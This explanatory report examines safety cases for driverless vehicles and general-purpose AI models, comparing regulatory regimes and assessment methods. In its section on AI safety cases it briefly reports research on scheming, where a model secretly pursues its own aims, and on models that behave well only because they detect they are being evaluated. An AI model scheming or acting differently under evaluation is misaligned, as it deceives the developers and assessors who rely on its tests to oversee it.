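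The simulator needs its own justification. The night-time claim for the van (C2b) failed because nobody had compared simulated images with real ones, and a rule requiring manufacturers to show that their simulators are credible would expose that gap before approval. The Alliance called the draft GTR's rules on simulation "extremely prescriptive" because some extend to the qualifications of individual staff. Its objection has some merit, since a well-qualified engineer can still build a poor simulator.

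### Coverage, and who chooses the target

Coverage is how fully a set of tests represents the conditions the system will meet. Paragraph 7.3.2.16(a), as Foretellix quotes it, requires the safety case to explain the "methodology, metrics, and targets used to determine reasonable ODD coverage". The manufacturer therefore has to commit to a measure and a target, which UL 4600 requires less directly. But the paragraph gives no figure, and the measured coverage can depend heavily on how the manufacturer divides up the ODD.

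Suppose the van's developer uses two light conditions, two road surfaces, three kinds of pedestrian and four speed bands. This gives 2 × 2 × 3 × 4 = 48 combinations. Simulation covers 40, the test track 12 and public roads 9. Many of these overlap, so together they cover 44 combinations, or 92%. The four untested combinations are wheelchair users on wet roads at night, one in each speed band. This coverage would meet a 90% target.

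An assessor might then point out that the district has narrow lanes, main roads and a pedestrianised square. Adding these three types of street gives 144 combinations, and the same tests of the same van might cover only 80 of them, or 56%. The developer now misses its target only because the conditions are divided more finely, and could meet it again by leaving out the types of street. The percentage means little until the assessor has agreed that this division reflects what makes driving in the district dangerous.

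Annex 7 of the regulation adds a second way of measuring coverage, which can refer to the scenarios in the tests or to the abilities that the ADS demonstrates in them. A simulation might include a wheelchair user at night who leaves the lane before the van needs to brake. The scenario would count as covered, but the run would provide no evidence that the van stops for wheelchair users. Foretellix recommends measuring both, and this example suggests it is right.

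Under the standard, real-world testing is one of the three "pillars" of validation, alongside simulation and track tests. A manufacturer can therefore submit the van's 200,000 kilometres, but it has to show which conditions those kilometres covered. Foretellix overstates the standard's position when it writes that "miles driven is not evidence", and the paragraphs it quotes don't support that claim.

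### How an authority assesses the case

Under No. 185, a type-approval authority examines the manufacturer's safety management system, its test environments and its safety case. Sidley notes that under the draft GTR, regulators may also ask for demonstrations, audits or more testing. UL 4600 gives an assessor less power because it is a voluntary standard, so a finding of non-conformance does not by itself keep a vehicle off the market.

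Three of the paragraphs that Foretellix quotes set out how the assessor judges the tests. The assessor checks whether "the combined coverage of the testing results from all pillars" is sufficient to support the claims. For the van, track tests at night could therefore fill a gap in the simulations. The assessor also considers whether the tests' coverage, consistency and relevance suit the safety case. The case counts as robust only if the testing "provides reasonable coverage of foreseeable operating conditions and events", including conditions at and beyond the limits of the ODD.

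Foretellix calls this last paragraph a "pass/fail criterion", which is true in that an authority could reject a case for poor coverage. But applying it requires more judgment than checking a braking distance, which two laboratories could measure and agree on. Two authorities could disagree about whether 92% of 48 combinations was reasonable in the van's case, and under mutual recognition a manufacturer would need to persuade only one of them.

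The authority can also run its own tests. A European Commission proposal from April 2026, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would let the assessor choose scenarios using the system description, the safety concept and the claims in the case. For the van, a sensible choice would be a pedestrian in a dark coat at night, because the claim about night-time braking depends on a simulator. These confirmatory tests may also be virtual if they stay within the simulator's capabilities, but the pedestrian test would need the real van.

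In September 2026, Britain submitted a list, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, of inconsistencies in No. 185. Some requirements have no corresponding assessment, and some assessments have no corresponding requirement. Britain asked whether to align the assessment section with the rest, simplify it or remove it. Until the drafters settle this, a manufacturer could meet every written requirement and still face an unexpected question from the assessor.

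After approval, the manufacturer has to monitor the ADS in service and report significant safety events, so the authority can compare the claims in the safety case with what happens on the road. The European Commission has studied which safety performance indicators might help, using a dataset with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with an area under the curve of 0.883, which means it would rank a random crash as more dangerous than a random stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. That is a good result, but crashes are so rare that even this indicator would raise many false alarms. Another limitation is that the dataset records human drivers, and an ADS may have different kinds of crashes.

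### What the guidance leaves to judgement

The drafters are also writing a Guidance and Interpretation Document, which adds no new obligations but is meant to help manufacturers and authorities apply both texts consistently. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), the working party responsible for automated vehicles sent a revised version to the World Forum in September 2026, for possible adoption in March 2027. If both timetables hold, No. 185 will enter into force about two months before the guidance is adopted.

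The drafting papers show where the experts could not agree on more exact wording or decided against it. An earlier version of the guidance on scenario selection referred to numbers of users and to statistical methods for choosing a sample size. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) reports that the European Commission proposed a text without either in April 2026. The proposed text encourages the manufacturer to explain why it chose its scenarios and justify their overall number, which depends on the intended use and the ODD.

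Statistics could have given a minimum number of tests. If the van stops correctly in all of 400 independent runs, an engineer can be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than about 1 in 130 such encounters (roughly 3 divided by 400). An authority that wanted fewer than 1 failure in 1,000 would need about 3,000 runs without a failure. But the calculation assumes the runs are a random sample of the encounters the van will have. Developers choose many scenarios because they are difficult, so the figure could look more exact than it is. There was a reasonable case for removing the statistics, though it leaves a small developer with little idea how many tests an authority will expect.

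The Commission also proposed guidance on judging coverage, under which an assessor would consider four things together: the operating environment, the abilities the ADS must show, the types of scenario, and compliance with the rules of the road. According to a footnote in GlobalAutoRegs' summary, none of the four can robustly document coverage alone. The guidance would help with the van, because an assessor who considered the operating environment would probably ask about the pedestrianised square, but it sets no target for coverage.

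The experts failed to agree on criticality, which is roughly how close a situation comes to a crash. For example, a van travelling at 40 km/h would reach a pedestrian 25 metres ahead in 2.25 seconds. An engineer who sets the threshold at 3 seconds would call this situation critical, while one who sets it at 2 seconds would call it normal driving. According to GlobalAutoRegs, several options for the guidance failed to win consensus, and the compromises added nothing worthwhile to the World Forum's 2024 guidelines. The sub-group on testing therefore decided in the summer of 2026 to offer no further guidance.

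The benchmark of the competent and careful driver was just as hard to define. In May 2026 Britain proposed that manufacturers explain how they work out and apply the benchmark, with allowance for national differences. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) mentions two families of method, comparing the ADS with a reference driver and examining behaviour. A later version, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, allows manufacturers to combine methods without presuming that any is better.

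The choice of method could decide whether the van passes. If the reference driver takes one second to react, they would travel 11.1 metres at 40 km/h before braking and 14 metres while braking, and would just fail to stop for a pedestrian 25 metres away. The van needs only 19.6 metres to stop, so it does better. A method based on behaviour might test whether the van slows down beside parked cars before anyone appears, as a careful driver would. The van could fail this test, despite passing the first comparison, if it relies on its fast reactions and keeps going at 40 km/h.

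A manufacturer might instead compare the van with accident statistics. Under the later version of the guidance, manufacturers should select and interpret such data carefully. Ordinary accident figures include drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so a vehicle could be safer than the average driver but less safe than a competent and careful one.

Another proposal, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would add that the examples in the guidance are neither exhaustive nor compulsory. Each safety case would have to fit its own system and ODD, and assessors would judge it "on its own merits". An assessor therefore couldn't treat an example as a rule and reject an unusual design for departing from it. Nor could an assessor reject a weak method simply because the guidance describes a stronger one.

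GlobalAutoRegs gives no outcome for the proposals on sample size, coverage, the driver benchmark or individual merits. It does mark one smaller change as "accepted as amended". That change is a note that the guidance contains no advice on reporting when an ADS needed remote help with a driving situation. This and the decision on criticality are the two clearest agreements in these papers, and neither adds further guidance. The World Forum could still change the text before its vote in March.

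Two further problems remain for the next phase of drafting. Japan has raised the issue of "end-to-end" systems, in which a single AI model handles everything from perceiving the road to deciding what to do. Engineers could still measure how quickly a van with such a system commands braking, but they would find it harder to explain a slow response or reproduce it after an accident. Britain has asked what would happen if a supplier obtained approval for an ADS and sold it to several vehicle makers. One audit could then cover many vehicles, but the supplier might withhold information from the companies that install its system, and it could be unclear who is legally responsible.

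### The American dispute over self-certification

American manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, rather than applying for type approval. NHTSA can investigate and order a recall afterwards. As of May 2026, according to Inside Global Tech, the United States had no federal safety rule specifically for automated driving systems.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation supports safety cases and supported the World Forum's vote for the GTR, but it opposes having a regulator review the case before a vehicle goes on sale. The Alliance argues that NHTSA has neither the legal authority nor the technical staff for this, that the GTR sets no deadline for a decision and no route of appeal, and that a long review could delay technology that would save lives. It would prefer NHTSA to audit documents and concentrate on problems that appear after deployment.

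It also maintains that no country yet has the technical capacity to assess safety cases in the depth that the GTR expects. If so, this is a serious problem for type approval, but also for the Alliance's own proposal, because an auditor who reads the van's safety case after launch needs to understand simulators and coverage just as well as one who reads it before. Postponing the review saves the manufacturer time but does not make the review any easier, and the van is already on public roads when the review takes place.

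The Alliance's legal objection is stronger. By law, federal safety standards must be objective, so that a manufacturer can determine for itself whether it complies. The Alliance argues that "competent and careful human driver" provides no objective measure, and that the GTR gives no guidance on how many scenarios are "sufficient". It also objects to the rule that the driving behaviour of an ADS "shall not cause collisions", because physics limits what any braking system can do. For now, it would rely on the GTR's general principle, the absence of unreasonable risk. But that phrase has no agreed measure either, and under self-certification the manufacturer is the first to decide how much risk is reasonable.

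The Alliance suggests treating the safety case as a duty to keep documents, separate from the standards for vehicle performance, which would avoid the requirement for an objective test. It also wants internal safety analyses protected from use in lawsuits. Manufacturers have reason to worry, because a good safety case records the doubts, or defeaters, that its authors considered, and a lawyer could quote them to a jury. A company that feared this might write fewer of them down, which would make the case less useful to everyone. But an injured pedestrian may have no better evidence than the safety case that the company knew about a hazard.

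The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 (H.R. 7390), a bill in the House of Representatives, takes an approach similar to the one the Alliance prefers. It lists what a manufacturer's safety case must contain and would allow the regulator to set "objective content requirements". The manufacturer would disclose the case to the regulator on request.

The word "objective" fits American law better than the GTR's "reasonable" and "sufficient" do, but it limits what the regulator can ask for. An official can check objectively whether a safety case contains a coverage target, but whether 90% of 48 combinations is a good target is a matter of judgement that a requirement about contents doesn't settle. Disclosure on request is also weak because the regulator has to know when to ask. Before a crash or a complaint, it may have little reason to ask for a particular company's case, so the first critical reader from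 outside might see the case only after somebody has been hurt. Type approval avoids this by making the authority read every case, but this causes the delays that the Alliance fears.

NHTSA is meanwhile updating its voluntary guidance. On 31 July 2026 it invited comments on possible chapters, including one on safety cases and another on verification and validation. The comment period runs until 31 July 2027, and NHTSA may extend it. The guidance could give American developers a common outline, but they would not be required to follow it.

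### Europe, Britain, California and China

The EU already had its own law, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the type approval of fully automated vehicles. Its current consolidated version dates from 24 March 2026. In addition to performance tests, it requires documents from the manufacturer showing that the ADS is free of unreasonable safety risks in the relevant scenarios and throughout its lifetime. A national approval authority sees these documents and can refuse approval.

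The 2022 text also included an indicative figure that the UN drafters left out, one death per 10 million hours of operation. For a van averaging 40 km/h, this would be one death per 400 million kilometres. Manufacturers could use other measures if they justified them, so the figure was a shared starting point for discussion between developers and authorities rather than a limit.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a benchmark close to the UN's. It requires the government to publish safety principles that aim for safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers". The Law Commissions, whose 2022 report led to the Act, recommended that companies submit a safety case when they apply for authorisation. The Secretary of State for Transport decides on the application and can later suspend or withdraw the authorisation.

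Developers of automated vehicles in California need permits from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, even though no federal agency approves the vehicles. The department can also take permits away. In October 2023 it suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company at the time, after a Cruise car dragged an injured pedestrian along a street in San Francisco.

In China, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology approves vehicle models before manufacturers can sell them. China's representative told the UN working party in January 2026 that the country's new national regulation drew on the draft GTR but included additional and more detailed provisions. Each country can adapt the GTR in this way. A manufacturer may therefore be able to reuse much of its safety case in China but will probably need further evidence.

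| Law | Who sees the safety case or equivalent documents | Who can keep the vehicle off the road |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 | The type-approval authority, or a technical service working for it | The authority, before sale |
| GTR No. 26 | Whoever national law names | Depends on national law |
| SELF DRIVE Act, if Congress passes it | NHTSA, on request | NHTSA, mainly by acting after sale |
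| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | The type-approval authority | The authority, before sale |
| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act | Officials acting for the Secretary of State | The Secretary of State, before or after authorisation |
| California's permit rules | The Department of Motor Vehicles | The department, by refusing or suspending a permit |
| China's approval system | The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | The Ministry, before sale |

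## Safety cases for general-purpose AI models

Vehicle regulators can ask how well a manufacturer's tests cover the operational design domain because every automated vehicle has one. A general-purpose AI model, such as the one behind a chatbot, has no equivalent. It might summarise a tenancy agreement for one person and write code for a bank, and its developer chose neither task. Other companies also connect the model to their own tools and data, which changes what it can do.

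The developer doesn't fully know the system either. As Lee, Zhu and colleagues point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), conventional engineers build to a specification, but AI developers train a model on a simple objective, such as predicting the next word, and discover its abilities afterwards.

No sector standard specifies what evidence a safety case for a general-purpose AI model must include. Instead, companies write their own policies, such as Anthropic's AI Safety Levels and Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) compares these with safety integrity levels, which are usually set by industry standards rather than by individual developers. Researchers also disagree about which harms a safety case should cover. Some consider only catastrophes, such as thousands of deaths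 or billions of dollars of damage. Feakins and colleagues object that a model that flatters its users could cause psychological harm without reaching that scale.

### A proposal in four parts

Much of the later research starts from a proposal by Buhl, Sett and colleagues in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024). "Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose systems. The proposal adapts the British defence definition and divides a safety case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. The researchers illustrate each part with a sketch for an imaginary model, but they don't claim the sketch would be good enough for a real one.

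| Part | What the developer states | In the sketch |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The system, its safeguards, who can use it, and which changes would require a new case | Anyone with a free account can use the model online. The case allows for a year of improvements in prompting and tools, and for a limited amount of extra training |
| Objectives | What "safe enough" means | The yearly probability of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths is below 1 in 10 million |
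| Arguments | Why the evidence shows that the system meets the objectives | The model is not capable enough to cause serious harm, because it stays below a set of capability limits |
| Evidence | Test results, expert judgements and other support | Experts' advice on the limits, capability tests, a report from outside testers and a forecast of later improvements |

Scope is the most obvious difficulty. Nobody can assess every situation in which millions of people might use a model, so Buhl and colleagues suggest that developers may have to write cases for particular applications instead of general release. That would restore something like an ODD, but it would give up the open-ended use that makes these models valuable.

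The probability in the sketch's objective is also far too small to test directly, since 1 in 10 million per year corresponds to one mass-casualty event in 10 million years of operation. The argument therefore relies on capabilities. Experts decide which abilities would make such an event possible, and evaluators check whether the model has them. The warrant is that a model below every capability limit also keeps the yearly probability below 1 in 10 million. A model's failure on a chemistry test doesn't establish that probability, and neither does the judgment of an expert panel unless the panel explains how it derived the probability from the ability. Buhl and colleagues accept that early cases may use such proxies and want later ones to measure risk more directly.

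An argument from inability no longer holds once the model can cause the harm in question. The developer must then argue that safeguards prevent the harm, that the model reliably refrains from causing it, or that other AI systems have verified the model's safety. In 2024 researchers had no well-established methods for supporting any of these three arguments. Models have become much more capable since then, so developers increasingly need them.

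Research on safety cases for AI models has grown quickly. The UK's AI Security Institute added safety cases to its research programme in 2024, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind included them in their safety policies. Other researchers have published a template for arguing that a model lacks dangerous hacking skills, an example case for safeguards against misuse, and a method for linking claims to live measurements so that the case is updated as the model changes.

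Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, think this research uses the term "safety case" without adopting enough of the practice. Much of it considers only whether a finished model is safe to release. They argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers reduced the risk at each stage of design, not just because it didn't crash in tests. An AI developer should likewise record, for example, what it did about dangerous material in the training data. This criticism is fair for most of the published sketches, but less so for Buhl and colleagues, who also recommend starting the case during development and updating it after release.

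### Classes of claim, argument and evidence

Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies from this literature that were available by August 2025 and found that no more than a tenth linked claims to monitoring after release. Many also included claims that a system was no worse than some baseline, without establishing how safe the baseline was.

One classification has three types of safety claim. An assertion-based claim states that the system is safe, either outright or compared with another system. A constrained claim states that it is safe under certain conditions, such as text-only use by authorised staff. A capability-based claim states that the system can't do something harmful, for example because it has no internet access. The classification also sorts arguments into six classes, each of which can fail in a different way.

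| Class of argument | Reason for believing the system is safe | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrative | Several layers of protection each meet their criteria | One cause defeats several layers at once |
| Comparative | The system does no worse than a reference | The reference is not safe enough |
| Risk-based | The estimated risk is below a threshold | The estimate depends on guesses |
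| Causal | Engineers found the cause of a failure and removed it | The failure had a second cause |
| Capability-oriented | The system lacks a dangerous ability or cannot use it | The tests failed to bring out the ability |
| Normative | The system complies with an accepted standard or framework | Compliance does not make it safe |

Evidence falls into seven classes: tests and user studies, benchmark comparisons, risk models, expert judgement, formal proofs, records from real use, and analysis of the model's internal workings. The classes overlap on purpose, so one argument can belong to two of them.

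Some of the paper's examples are weaker than their labels suggest. In one, a developer argues that its system complies with the company's own safety framework, and that any system that complies has an acceptable level of risk. The paper classes this argument as deductive, and the conclusion does follow, but the second premise assumes nearly everything the developer needs to prove. Buhl and colleagues anticipated this problem and require a safety case to justify the framework as well as show compliance with it.

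In this scheme, a reusable template is a partly completed argument that combines a type of claim with suitable reasoning and evidence. Lee and colleagues combine these templates into four patterns for recurring problems: abilities that emerge only in testing, tasks with no correct answer to check against, frequent updates, and conflicting safety thresholds. In the pattern for updates, the top claim is that the system remains acceptably safe after a given change. The developer supports this claim with a change-control procedure, a comparison with the previous version, and safety indicators that stay within preset limits.

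### No worse than what?

The case study applies the second pattern to a government pilot. Two people normally score each supplier's bid for a contract independently, then settle any differences. In the pilot, OpenAI's GPT-4o replaced one of them. The top claim is that the new process is "at least as safe, fair, and reliable" as the old one. Across 200 synthetic bids, average inconsistency was 3.0% for pairs of people and 2.8% for a person paired with the model. Lee and colleagues conclude that the government can safely adopt the new process, because 2.8% is below both the human figure and a preset threshold of 5%.

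If these figures are shares of tenders, the difference of 0.2 percentage points is less than half a tender in 200. The usual 95% interval around 2.8% would then run from about 1% to 6%, which includes the 5% threshold. The paper reports 95% confidence that inconsistency is below 5%, so it may be using a finer measure, such as disagreements over individual scores. The pattern also uses the threshold to limit how much worse the new system may be than the reference, while the case study uses it to limit the new system's own rate. A rate of 4.9% would therefore pass in the case study, although it is over 60% higher than the rate for two humans.

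Data from more tenders could settle whether the two rates differ, but not whether the human process is an acceptable baseline. Lee and colleagues do not justify this baseline because procurement policy already accepts it. The policy authorises officials to use two human reviewers, but it doesn't show how often two reviewers choose the wrong supplier. The omission is odd, since the paper criticises other safety cases for poorly defined baselines and its own pattern includes a step for justifying the baseline.

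Consistency can't fill this gap, because if both reviewers undervalue bids from small firms, they will agree and be unfair every time. Errors may also spread differently, because human reviewers vary, whereas one model used across a whole government could repeat the same mistake in every tender.

To defend the baseline, the government would need evidence about the human process, such as how often auditors or courts overturn its decisions, and someone would have to judge that rate tolerable. The government would also have to show that synthetic tenders resemble real ones, the kind of warrant missing from the delivery van's night-time claim.

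Comparing each update with the previous version could also miss a gradual decline. If each update is allowed to be one percentage point worse than the last, five updates could raise inconsistency from 3% to 8% without failing a single comparison. The fixed 5% limit, despite its faults, would detect this increase.

### What the EU Code of Practice requires

The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is the closest thing to an official safety case requirement for these models. It applies only to models with "systemic risk", a category for the most capable ones. The Code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025) reported, when the Commission received the final Code, that the Commission's AI Office would be able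 to enforce the underlying rules from August 2026 for new models and August 2027 for existing ones.

A developer that signs the Code sends the AI Office a Model Report for each new model. Under Measure 7.2, the report must contain a "detailed justification" of why the model's systemic risks are acceptable, and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. This amounts to an explicit argument with a limited scope. Measure 7.3 covers the evidence, including all relevant test results, how the developer scored them, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Submitting only the test results would not meet the Code. The AI Office can let a developer acting in good faith submit the full report up to 15 business days late, but the interim version must still include the justification.

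The developer also sets the acceptance criterion. For four risks (mass-casualty weapons, loss of human control, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation), it must define measurable tiers of capability, at least one of which the model has not reached. It must explain why its use of these tiers keeps the risk acceptable, and add a safety margin for errors such as tests that underestimate the model's capabilities. The Code sets no maximum probability of harm and allows risk estimates as vague as "moderate". Two developers could therefore comply while tolerating very different risks, much as they could under UL 4600.

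The Code also allows a "no worse than" argument. A developer may treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" if the developer foresees no materially different way for the model to cause harm, the model scores no higher than a reference model on relevant benchmarks (apart from negligible differences), and nothing else suggests a material increase in risk. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a company releasing three sizes of model together. If the company can demonstrate that the largest is safe and gives the others similar safeguards, repeating all the work makes little sense. A model that qualifies as similarly safe or safer for every identified risk is exempt from the six-monthly updates that the Code otherwise requires for a company's most capable models.

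A model can qualify as a reference model if its developer completed the Code's full risk assessment, or if it was on the market before the Code came out in July 2025. In either case, the developer must know the model well and have no reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable. For an older model, a lack of evidence of danger can therefore substitute for evidence of safety. Buhl and colleagues instead presume that a system is unsafe until a convincing argument shows otherwise.

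Outsiders may never see the justification. Developers have to publish a summary of the Model Report only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The summary must describe the safeguards and the results of the risk assessment in general terms, but the Code does not specifically require it to include the argument that connects them.

### What developers publish

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the chapter's minimum standard far higher than current industry practice. Developers already publish two kinds of document that contain parts of a safety case. The first is a safety framework, which sets out how a company will manage risk across all its models. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) lists frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but none from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba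 Cloud. A framework can supply thresholds for a safety case, but not evidence that a particular model meets them.

The second is the system card, a report that accompanies a new model and describes its tests and safeguards. Buhl and colleagues think that system cards "arguably" make inability arguments already. Feakins and colleagues describe the reasoning in them as implicit, so the reader has to work out why the results mean that the model is safe to release. Reports of research results can also leave out this reasoning. OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research reported that a training method cut the risk of scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, from over 10% to under 1%. To turn this into a safety argument, OpenAI would have to explain why the remaining risk is acceptable and how the test situations relate to ordinary use.

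Researchers have published more explicit arguments than these. Feakins and colleagues drew an illustrative one in GSN for a frontier model, and it contrasts usefully with the tender case.

| | Frontier model (Feakins and colleagues) | Tender evaluation (Lee and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | The system "does not lead to catastrophic impact" | The process is at least as safe, fair and reliable as two human reviewers |
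| Scope | Development, release and later use of an unnamed model, with two example hazards: help with mass-casualty weapons, and a model that only appears to share its developer's aims | One task, with one human reviewer and GPT-4o |
| Acceptance criterion | The developer has controlled the hazards as thoroughly as possible | Inconsistency no higher than for two humans, and below 5% |

The first case addresses the harms that worry governments most, but its top claim has no testable threshold. Taken literally, the claim is also stronger than "acceptably safe", because it leaves no room for residual risk. The tender case has figures that an assessor can check, but they cover only a small part of what could go wrong. Neither case could replace the other, because a government that uses GPT-4o to score bids needs an argument about its own procurement process and depends on OpenAI for any argument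 about what else the model can do. OpenAI may also update the model without the government's agreement, and the 200 tenders would then be evidence about an earlier version.

### Whether the science is too young

Critics can reasonably ask whether anyone knows enough to write these arguments, and Buhl and colleagues concede much of this point. The field has no settled method, developers can't explain in detail how their models work, and experts disagree about how much assurance existing tests provide. A model might also behave well during an evaluation because it detects that it is being evaluated. Buhl and colleagues warn that if these problems remain unsolved, safety cases could be unreliable and biased, and people could still trust them too much.

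The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt goes further. Feakins and colleagues report that he thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning they make people's reasoning worse, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. A team that has to argue for release may well look for support instead of problems. Feakins and colleagues share his concern about "paper safety", where the document merely confirms a decision already made. They propose collecting evidence about risk throughout development and building the argument from it.

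Buhl and colleagues reply that developers need to write safety cases to improve the methods, because an explicit argument exposes flaws that a collection of results can hide. The tender case supports this view. It lists the possible arguments and marks the one for the baseline as "not selected", so a reader can find the gap in minutes. A report that gave only the figures of 2.8% and 3.0% would have looked more convincing. However, this is only one example, and Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work in any industry.

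They also advise decision-makers not to rely on early cases until the methods are more robust. That advice is hard to follow when a company has a finished model and competitors about to release theirs. Buhl and colleagues take a firmer position on sufficiently advanced systems, arguing that a developer should not deploy one if the science is still too immature for anyone to write an adequate safety case. But where safety cases are voluntary, the company that would lose money by waiting also decides whether its own case is adequate.

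## How assessors judge a safety case and where judgement fails

A company that judges its own safety case has an interest in the outcome, so many regimes involve an independent assessor. The first difficulty is reading the case. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) notes that the safety case for an air traffic control system may exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 supporting documents. The paper describes a four-stage review that Kelly proposed in 2007 and the GSN standard now uses. The assessor identifies the argument, checks the notation for mistakes, checks that the author has written down enough to judge, and then tries to defeat the argument. Finding the argument in hundreds of pages takes so much work that some reviewers comment mainly on the presentation and never get to challenging the content.

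### From the top claim to the verdict

An assessor who gets that far should start with the top claim, because a well-supported claim can still be the wrong one. The driverless delivery van's developer claims that it stops for pedestrians who step out at least 25 metres ahead, at up to 40 km/h, in one district. If the operator also plans to use the van in the next town, where traffic moves at 50 km/h, good evidence for that claim doesn't show that the van would be safe there. *MASSC Issue 3*, the UK Ministry of Defence's manual on safety cases for military aircraft, includes questions for this stage, such as whether current or planned use deviates from the intended use and who authorised the deviation.

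Next, the assessor checks whether each step follows. A useful method is to suppose that all the lower claims are true and look for a way the upper one could still be false. An assessor could notice this way, without reading any test reports, that the van's case also needs a claim that the van keeps braking until it has stopped. The Ministry's manual lists some of the faults that Britain's Health and Safety Executive found when it reviewed many real safety cases. They include assertions in place of reasoning, unstated assumptions, and major hazards that nobody had studied because nobody had identified them.

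The assessor turns next to the test reports. The developer says that all 60 stops on wet asphalt took less than 14 metres. The assessor would want to know who measured the distances, whether the van carried its full load, which software it ran and whether anyone discarded a run. The Executive also complained about data of "uncertain pedigree", and about authors who didn't consider how that uncertainty affected the rest of the analysis.

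Finally, the assessor asks how the developer tried to prove itself wrong. Def Stan 00-56 requires engineering work that can detect counter-evidence, so a contractor should be able to produce failed tests, abandoned designs and user complaints. A contractor with no such records may have an excellent system, but more often it has not looked for problems.

NCC Group (2024), which owns Adelard, suggests wording for the verdict that cites the case "and an examination of other relevant documentation", then continues "I judge the proposed system to be" and ends with a conclusion such as "adequately safe" or "unsafe". Anyone who uses this wording takes personal responsibility for the judgement and implies that they have looked at more than the developer chose to include in the case.

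### Checking the logic apart from the evidence

Rushby wants assessors to judge the reasoning and the evidence by different methods. In logic, anyone who accepts A and accepts that A implies B has to accept B, whatever the letters stand for. If the steps between claims are deductive, a disagreement about them has a right answer. Engineers have to judge whether 60 stops are enough to establish the braking distance, and no rule of logic can settle it. Rushby objects that Toulmin's scheme gives up this separation. Toulmin was interested in subjects such as ethics and aesthetics, where people may not agree on the premises.

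Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, divide the evidence again. A "measured claim" states what the evidence is, for example that the van's slowest response in 20,000 simulated night-time encounters took 0.46 seconds. A "useful claim" states what the evidence means, which here is that the van responds within half a second at night. To judge the move from one to the other, an assessor can use a measure named after the statistician I. J. Good:

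log [ P(E | C) / P(E | not C) ]

C is the useful claim and E is the measured one. The ratio compares the probability of E if C is true with its probability if C is false. Suppose a van with inadequate brakes would overrun 14 metres in 1 stop out of 20. It would have a 4.6% chance of passing 60 tests in a row, while a van with good brakes would almost certainly pass. The ratio is about 21, so the tests distinguish good brakes from inadequate ones fairly well. Now suppose the simulator's night images are much clearer than real ones. The van would pass in simulation whether or not it could detect people in a real street, so the ratio is close to 1 and its logarithm close to 0. The assessor would then learn almost nothing about the van from the 20,000 simulated encounters.

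The separation makes an assessor's work more orderly, but a logician still can't do that work alone. An author can make almost any step deductive by adding a premise such as "these are all the ways in which the van could fail to stop". The step is then valid, but all of the doubt has moved into the premise. If the premise is false, only someone who understands vans will notice.

### Putting a number on confidence

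By the end of this process the assessor usually has many small doubts and no obvious way to combine them. Expressing the overall doubt in words doesn't help much. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that people planning the Bay of Pigs invasion understood "fair chance" in different ways, which contributed to the failure. They also give an example of numbers misleading people. Before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, engineers had serious concerns about its seals in cold weather, but managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the risk.

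The simplest calculation multiplies the confidence in each claim. If an assessor is 95% confident in each of four independent claims about the van, the result is 81%. A more cautious version adds up the four 5% doubts and subtracts the total from 100%, which gives 80%. Neither works for a large case. With 100 claims at 99% each, multiplication gives 37% and adding the doubts gives zero. Bloomfield and Rushby used to recommend both methods but no longer do so for general use, because confidence in the top claim always comes out very low and hardly depends on the argument.

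More elaborate techniques can produce implausible results. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined twelve of them for NASA. Five used Bayesian networks, which link probabilities in a diagram. Six used theories that record uncertainty separately from disbelief, and one took a weighted average. Graydon and Holloway reproduced the inventors' examples where they could, then changed the inputs to see whether the output remained plausible. They found counterexamples to nine techniques. They could not test the other three this way, because two had no reproducible worked example and the third's example did not suit the exercise.

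In one counterexample, a system has 21 hazards. The technique calculates a score from 0 to 1 for how far the evidence supports the claim that the developer has dealt with all of them.

| Version of the argument | Support for the main claim | Result |
|---|---:|---|
| Reasonable evidence for all 21 hazards | 0.801 | Acceptable |
| The support for one hazard's elimination falls from 0.800 to 0.050 | 0.765 | Acceptable |
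| The same system and evidence, but the analysts list 19 of the hazards as one | 0.079 | Unacceptable |

An assessor would expect the opposite, because a hazard with almost no evidence behind it should hold up approval, while relabelling the hazards changes nothing about the system. When Graydon and Holloway tested another technique, they reduced confidence in the completeness of the hazard list from 99.9% to 0.1%, and confidence that the system was safe fell only from 90% to 86%. A third technique scores a hazard log partly on whether there is information about the staff's competence, so it could give full marks for engineers whose records show a long history of incompetence.

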